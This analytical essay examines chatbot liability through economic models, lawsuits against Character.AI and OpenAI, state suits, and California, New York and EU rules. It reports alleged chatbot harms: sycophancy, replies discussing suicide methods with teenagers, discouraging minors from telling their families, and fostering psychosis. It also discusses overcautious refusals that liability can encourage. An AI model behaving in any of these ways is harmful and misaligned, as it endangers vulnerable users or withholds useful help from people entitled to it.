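Verifiability did much worse than theory predicted. A seller could have removed its motive to cheat by setting prices that earned it the same profit on both treatments, and customers should then have trusted it. Sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time. Showing users what a chatbot did may likewise achieve little if the maker still profits from doing the wrong thing.

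Even with none of the four protections in force, 27% of sellers always gave the right treatment, at a cost to themselves. Some chatbot makers may also do more for safety than the market rewards.

The experiment shows what perfect liability can do. Sellers were unable to choose a treatment that would fail, so nobody had to sue, prove anything or collect damages. This made the rule closer to a fully enforced minimum standard than to a court system. Customers also learned after every round whether their treatment had worked, feedback that chatbot users often lack.

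### Does competition reduce the need for liability?

If competition makes a firm protect its reputation, the law might need to do less. In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) model a firm whose reputation and legal liability both encourage safety. They find that the two together can be enough even when liability covers only part of the harm.

The earlier reputation example shows how liability and reputation combine. With a 1% yearly chance of discovery, a maker that could save $10 per user by cutting a safeguard needed a yearly profit of $100 per user to have enough reason to keep it. If cutting the safeguard also raised the damages the maker paid by an average of $6 per user, the net saving would be $4 and the profit needed would fall to $40.

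Chen and Hua find that when rival products become more alike, a firm gains less from a good reputation, so the best level of liability rises. Adding more firms can either raise or lower that level. A liability rule that suited a market with two chatbots might therefore be too weak or too strong for one with ten.

One argument against making firms pay for all the harm their products cause is that people who expect full compensation may be less careful. This could matter for someone who follows a chatbot's investment advice without checking it. It seems a poor reason to limit compensation for suicide or psychosis, since few people would risk either for a payment.

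### Harm that nobody can prove

Liability gives makers less reason to take care when few victims can prove their case. If only one in ten does, the maker in the first example expects to pay $1 in compensation with no care and 40 cents with basic care. Basic care would save it 60 cents but cost $1, so it provides none, as it did when users noticed only a tenth of the harm. At least one in six victims would have to win full compensation to make basic care worthwhile for the maker.

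If only one in ten cases of harm reached court, courts could in principle make up for the rest by awarding ten times the harm in each case they saw. But they would need to know what share of cases they were missing, and nobody knows this for chatbots. Transcripts help victims because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote, a more exact record than most accident victims have, but they don't show what would have happened if it had written something else.

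Zhang and colleagues expect liability to be most useful when mistakes are seriously harmful and traceable but users cannot detect them in advance. A chatbot that gives a suicidal person detailed instructions for killing themselves fits this description fairly well, but one that fails to ask why someone has stopped eating does not.

### Firms that cannot pay, and their insurers

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a maker worth $32 million, about what the winning bidder offered for Character.AI's platform, has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $320,000. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year but save the company only $160,000. Competition can make this worse if it leaves firms with little profit to put aside.

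Insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million a year, and could offer to halve the premium if the company installed the safeguard, saving the company at least $5 million a year. But the company has no reason to pay millions for this policy when its own expected loss is $320,000, so the law might have to require the insurance.

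*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers would act as private regulators. They can audit a company, refuse cover or make it follow a safety code. But insurance also weakens a company's motive to be careful, because someone else pays for the harm, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Insurers also compete, and some have underpriced risks to win customers. Competition might therefore lead both a chatbot maker and its insurer to neglect hidden safety.

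Trout thinks insurance has less potential for small risks and accidents that harm a product's own customers, because market forces already encourage care. That reasoning is weaker for properties that customers can't see. Trout's main proposal is compulsory cover for catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. This cover would do little for an individual in a crisis. Trout has a professional interest in the subject because he works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the research.

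### Terms of use, and people who never agreed to them

A company may try to escape liability by making customers accept the risk in its terms of use. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) models customers who differ in how much they enjoy a product and how often it harms them. In the model, if the customers at greatest risk also gain the most overall, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little in safety.

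For example, suppose four-fifths of a companion chatbot's users value it at $10 a month and are never harmed, while the other fifth value it at $30 and suffer an average of $10 in harm. The maker charges $10 because a higher price would drive away the larger group. A safeguard costing 50 cents per user would prevent all the harm, which averages $2 across all users. But the larger group won't pay extra for it, and the smaller group will stay without it, so the maker leaves it out and disclaims responsibility, even if everyone understands the risk. Hua and Spier conclude that the law has to limit such disclaimers to make products safer.

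People harmed by a product they don't use haven't accepted its terms and can't punish its maker by leaving. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger for these victims than for customers. This argument clearly applies to people whose photographs Grok altered. It is less clear-cut when the victims are a customer's family. Daughety and Reinganum mention a smoker's household, and the parents of a teenager who uses a companion chatbot are in a similar position.

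### When caution does harm

Liability can also make a chatbot too cautious. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the safe dose of a medicine. A frank answer is worth $1 to each of 999 people and causes the other person $500 of harm. Answering does $499 more good than harm. But the maker expects to pay $500 in damages if the chatbot answers and perhaps to lose $100 in business if it doesn't, so the maker has the chatbot refuse.

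Competition helps here, because users notice refusals and can go elsewhere. If refusing lost the maker more than $500, it would let its AI answer. Competition can therefore limit the refusals that liability encourages, while liability protects the safety that users can't see. This balance may fail for people in distress, because a maker that fears lawsuits might end conversations with them, and they may be less able than other users to find something better.

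Liability may also discourage products that are safer overall if courts are harsher on novel risks than on familiar ones, as the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues. A chatbot might comfort many people who would otherwise have talked to nobody, but a court would hear from the family of someone it failed and not from the people it helped.

Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing liability for companies that pass an audit or certification. This "safe harbour" would give companies a reason to be tested and less reason to refuse harmless questions. The choice of test would be very important, because if companies could qualify with single-message tests, they would have legal protection even for failures in long conversations.

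### Are the lawsuits worth their cost?

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that liability is worth having for many widely sold products, mainly because it is expensive. They estimate from several studies of American lawsuits that each dollar that reaches a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

They also find little evidence that liability makes products safer:

- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but fatal accident rates did not fall any faster.
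- A study of American car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability. In five case studies of vehicle defects, its author concluded that other pressures would eventually have led to the same improvements.
- Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from about two a year to 217, while the vaccine stayed the same.

Polinsky and Shavell think customers and regulators already punish unsafe products. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%.

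Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this is too little evidence for abandoning a whole body of law. They argue that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, because an aircraft needs much of the same technology to fly as to avoid crashing, and biology limits how far a vaccine can be redesigned. They also cite 1983 interviews in which executives of large firms said liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear direction. Markets can also be slow to respond to danger. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them.

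Goldberg and Zipursky's other objection is that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation reinforce one another, so the other two would not work as well without lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell accept that litigation can draw attention to hidden dangers. Kentucky's lawsuit, for example, made public the email warning Character.AI about an abusive reply. Goldberg and Zipursky also believe that people wronged by a company should be able to hold it to account, whatever the effect on safety, while Polinsky and Shavell leave fairness out of their calculation.

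Although ChatGPT is widely sold, Polinsky and Shavell's sceptical argument about liability for such products applies less well to it, because the argument relies on customers learning about the danger. They acknowledge that customers often fail to do so when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace. Most of a chatbot's hidden safety properties involve harm of this kind. These features strengthen the case for liability, but they also make lawsuits harder to win, which limits what liability can achieve.

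Legal costs remain a serious objection. In the companion chatbot example, strict liability leads the maker to spend $1 per user on basic care, which leaves $4 of harm. If victims recover all of it, the lawsuits cost about another $4, bringing the total to about $9 per user, compared with $10 with no liability and no care. A negligence rule would lower the total to $5 if the maker met the standard of care and nobody sued, but only if courts could tell that the maker had met the standard.

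## Which liability rules now apply to chatbots, and have they changed firms' conduct?

Product liability, negligence and consumer protection law may apply to chatbots, but as of December 2026 it is unsettled in the United States whether a maker must pay when its chatbot contributes to a death. California and New York require makers of companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to suicidal users, and European Union rules that treat software as a product apply from 9 December. Makers added many protections, mostly for minors, soon after people sued them. They also faced pressure from publicity and regulators at the time, so the changes cannot be attributed to lawsuits alone.

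### The ruling in Garcia

The most influential American ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including defective design, negligence and deceptive practices. She treated the Character.AI app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where the harm came from ideas a character expressed.

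That line is easy to apply to age screening but hard to apply to crisis handling. A reply to a suicidal teenager consists of words, but releasing a model that answers such messages badly is a design decision. Another court could put the same failure on either side of the line.

Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that Judge Conway rejected this argument, but in her order she said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before a jury or an appeal court could consider either question. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

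### Raine and the cases that joined it

The Raines sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They challenge ChatGPT's crisis handling, its behaviour in long conversations and the testing of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, because its terms prohibited minors from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm.

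The 100 referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT often detected the danger. They don't show that its other replies were harmless, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and later discuss suicide methods. The misuse defence is weaker as an argument about safety, since teenagers predictably ignore terms of use and crisis safeguards are meant for people who are suicidal. A court might still reduce or refuse damages because of the misuse.

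The transcripts should help settle some of this. OpenAI filed them under seal, but says that the family chose to keep only part of them secret and that the court will decide what becomes public (OpenAI, 2025).

In February 2026 a California judge grouped the case with 11 others and paused them all until a single judge could take charge, according to the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Lawyers for other families had asked for the grouping, arguing that the cases involved the same product and defendants, and probably the same defences. They blamed design features such as lasting memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines opposed it.

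By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The litigation could last for years, and delay weakens the incentive to be careful. At an interest rate of 10%, damages of $10 million paid in five years cost a company the equivalent of only $6.2 million today, unless the court adds interest.

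Seven suits filed in November 2025 focus on testing before release. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). Three more suits followed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, he had no history of mental illness and police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI could not point to earlier risk factors, as it did in its defence against the Raines. The other two plaintiffs say that months of conversation made them psychotic. Their cases test whether firms are liable for gradual harm, the kind users are least able to notice.

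KQED reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### When the victim was not the user

Some victims never used the chatbot that allegedly harmed them. Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in April 2026 over a school shooting. They say the company was negligent because it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). They also call ChatGPT a defective product.

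In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI responded to a similar claim by saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked free speech, a defense that a victim's widow disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

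A duty to act on flagged accounts could discourage companies from looking for violent plans if it covered only what they knew, because a company that never looked would have nothing to report. Basing the duty on what a careful company would have found avoids this, but it also encourages companies to read more private conversations.

Related cases can also run in separate courts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A suit in California state court is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit is about whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, according to the Daily Journal (2026), a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead, a ruling that did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

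Courts can act faster when they only have to stop something. In the same month, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

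### States sue over what OpenAI told the public

State attorneys general mostly argue instead that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. This avoids much of the difficulty families face in proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because a state seeking penalties for deception can focus on what the company claimed and whether it was true.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general had opened a criminal investigation by the start of May, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

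On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and much identical text. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite the company's age ratings for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also claim that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or a serious attempt to identify which users were children.

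The states' legal claims differ. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to reveal personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their families. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa adds one about the testing of autonomous agents.

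Texas followed with a lawsuit on 23 October, accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceptive trade practices and of breaking the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety (Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026)). Texas wrote that act for services where users socialise with one another, so OpenAI may argue it doesn't cover a chatbot. The state wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

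Such a penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $50,000 if the court counted five misleading statements, or $10 billion if it counted one million misled Texans.

| Case | Hidden property at issue | Legal theory | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Age screening and crisis handling | Product defect, negligence and deceptive practices | Whether chatbot output is protected speech, because the parties settled |
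| *Raine* and the coordinated cases | Crisis handling, long conversations, sycophancy and testing | Product defect, failure to warn and negligence | Whether ChatGPT's design caused the harm |
| Florida | Testing before release, and risks to children | Many of the same claims as the eight states | Whether OpenAI is liable at all |
| Eight states | Sycophancy, crisis handling, age screening and children's data | Mainly deceptive marketing, with a design claim in Arizona | Whether OpenAI's general claims of safety were specific enough to be false |
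| Texas | Crisis handling and age screening | Deceptive marketing and a children's safety law | Whether that law covers chatbots, and how to count violations |

Deception claims, like penalties for breaking a published safety framework, may lead a company to promise less instead of making its product safer. They also do not affect a competitor that never promised anything.

In response to the lawsuit by eight states, OpenAI said it had protections "that many other AI products lack" and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The argument is self-interested but reasonable, because if only the market leader pays for harm, some users may move to a less careful company that nobody has sued.

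Politics can add to the imbalance. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI while running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). This doesn't show that Musk influenced the suit, and eight states had made similar claims nine days earlier. But officials who choose which companies to pursue can favour one competitor over another, and a statute that covers every maker is less likely to do that.

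### What California and New York require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some game characters and some voice assistants. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may be covered, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how its maker markets it.

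The law combines three instruments:

- Required safeguards. A maker must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and must publish its details. Users the maker knows to be minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break, and protection from sexually explicit content.
- Reporting. From July 2027, makers must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made and what procedures they use. The office will publish the data.
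- A right to sue. Someone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as legal fees.

The right to sue makes it easier to show that a maker did something wrong, since a missing procedure is simpler to prove than a careless design. The minimum payment helps people whose losses are hard to value. But people who sue still have to show that the violation injured them, and a maker whose procedure works poorly may have complied.

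Readers could misinterpret the published referral counts. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 suicidal users in a year, and the better one makes 8,000 referrals while the worse one makes 2,000. A reader who saw only those counts might conclude that the better chatbot was more dangerous. To compare them, the state would need to know how many of each chatbot's users needed a referral, or give both chatbots the same test.

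SB 243 also leaves gaps where users are least able to judge a chatbot's safety. The duty to refer users to crisis services applies when they express suicidal thoughts, so a company may not break the law if its chatbot misses scattered signs of depression. The extra protections for minors apply only if the company knows a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out users' ages.

A second California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

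New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also tell all users, including adults, that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Users cannot sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A full year at that rate would cost about $5.5 million, which is roughly what Character.AI earned in its best month but would hardly matter to OpenAI.

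Both states have pursued stronger protection for children. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a ban. In 2026 California legislators took up two more child-safety chatbot bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023 (AI Law Wiki, *AI & Law News for April 25, 2026*, 2026). A strict rule for minors would make age screening more important, but would also give firms more incentive to do it badly.

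### Europe's new rules on proof

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or a company's servers. The maker is strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or certain losses of property or data. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They can also cover an older chatbot if an update changes it substantially, which matters for products that change every few weeks.

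The directive can apply to free chatbots. According to its introduction, software counts as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that the company uses for more than security or compatibility. The directive also prevents makers from using their terms of service to escape liability, which is the tactic Hua and Spier warned about.

The most important change concerns proof. A victim normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

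1. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
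4. If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link, or both, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the earlier companion chatbot example, the maker had a reason to take basic care only if at least one victim in six won full compensation. Easier proof could raise the share above that level even if users understood no more than they do now.

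Someone harmed by a chatbot may still struggle to show that it was defective. Suicide has many causes, so a court might not see it as the typical result of a particular fault. Under the directive, a product is also not defective just because a better one exists. Evidence that a rival chatbot scored better in a crisis test would therefore support a claim but would not be enough to win it.

Another uncertainty is whether bad advice from a chatbot counts as a defect in the software or as information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could cite that case, and a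 victim could reply that the software itself generated the advice for one person, whereas a newspaper prints the same words for everyone.

A company may also avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries can restrict this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot qualify for it by skipping a test that already exists. This partly corrects the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified, that a duty to publish results discourages testing.

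The directive covers only strict liability. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which senators proposed in September 2025, would set a national liability rule by classifying AI systems as products. Victims, states and the federal government could sue over defective design or a failure to warn, and companies would be limited in using contracts to avoid liability. The GUARD Act, introduced a month later, would ban AI companions for minors and require makers to verify ages. It relies on prohibition and penalties, so it would do little for an adult whose chatbot encouraged a delusion.

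A national rule would treat competitors more equally than lawsuits by individual states do, but it could weaken protection if it replaced stricter state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws and to propose a national framework that would override many of them but spare child-safety laws. Rules for minors therefore seem more likely to survive politically than rules for everyone.

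### Did makers change because people sued?

Many protections arrived soon after a lawsuit, but other events usually happened in the same weeks.

| Period | Legal and public pressure | What makers did | Who was covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | Sewell Setzer's mother and then two Texas families sued Character.AI | Character.AI added crisis pop-ups and a separate model for teenagers | Mostly minors |
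| Early August 2025 | Press reports about delusions, and the *Garcia* ruling in May | OpenAI added break reminders and released GPT-5 | Everyone |
| 26 August–September 2025 | The Raines sued, the FTC began its inquiry and parents testified in the Senate | OpenAI promised and then launched parental controls | Minors with linked accounts |
| October–November 2025 | California enacted SB 243, New York's law took effect and senators introduced the GUARD Act | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors | Minors |
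| January 2026 | SB 243 took effect and the *Garcia* parties settled | OpenAI began estimating users' ages, and Meta announced its pause on characters for teenagers | Minors |
| June–August 2026 | Florida sued OpenAI, and Meta settled with states over social media | OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens | Minors |

The strongest evidence that lawsuits changed a firm's conduct comes from Character.AI in 2024. The company announced changes at about the time Setzer's mother sued and again within days of the Texas suit, before California or New York had a law on companion chatbots in force. But both suits received wide coverage, and the company might have reacted just as quickly to a damaging newspaper story.

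It is harder to tell why OpenAI introduced parental controls. It announced them on the day the Raines sued and launched them about five weeks later, so the suit may at least have influenced the timing. Between the announcement and the launch, the FTC demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies. The break reminders and GPT-5 came before the Raine suit, so OpenAI was already making some improvements. It might have feared suits like *Garcia* or been reacting to users and journalists.

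Character.AI's restriction on minors went further than SB 243 required. Its chief executive denied that lawsuits had decided the timing, but fear of more lawsuits and stricter laws may have mattered more than any rule in force at the time.

Separating the effect of lawsuits from that of publicity and regulation would require comparing companies. Suppose a company that has been sued raises its score on a test of crisis handling from 60 to 80, while a similar company that hasn't been sued goes from 60 to 75. Publicity and regulation affected both, so the suit might explain only the extra 5 points. Those 5 points could still understate the effect of liability, because the second company may have improved to avoid being sued.

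Researchers could also test the effect of state laws by holding the same simulated conversations from accounts in California and in a state without a law like SB 243, before and after January 2026. If replies improved only in California, SB 243 would be the likely reason. If they improved in both states, the makers might have applied California's rule nationally, or the law might have made no difference. Makers often release one version for everyone, and parental controls and Character.AI's restriction were not limited to states with new laws.

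Most of the changes protect minors, although many of the people suing OpenAI are adults or relatives of adults. Parental controls could not have helped Soelberg or the two plaintiffs who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. OpenAI also improved crisis handling for adults, though no law specifically addressed their long conversations or the chatbot's sycophancy.

Limits on minors are easier for the public to see than reductions in a chatbot's sycophancy toward adults, and they probably cost makers less. A legal threat strong enough to overcome competition should reduce sycophancy too, but there is little evidence that this has happened. This suggests that liability, publicity and regulation have together changed makers' conduct most where the changes were cheap and easy to notice.
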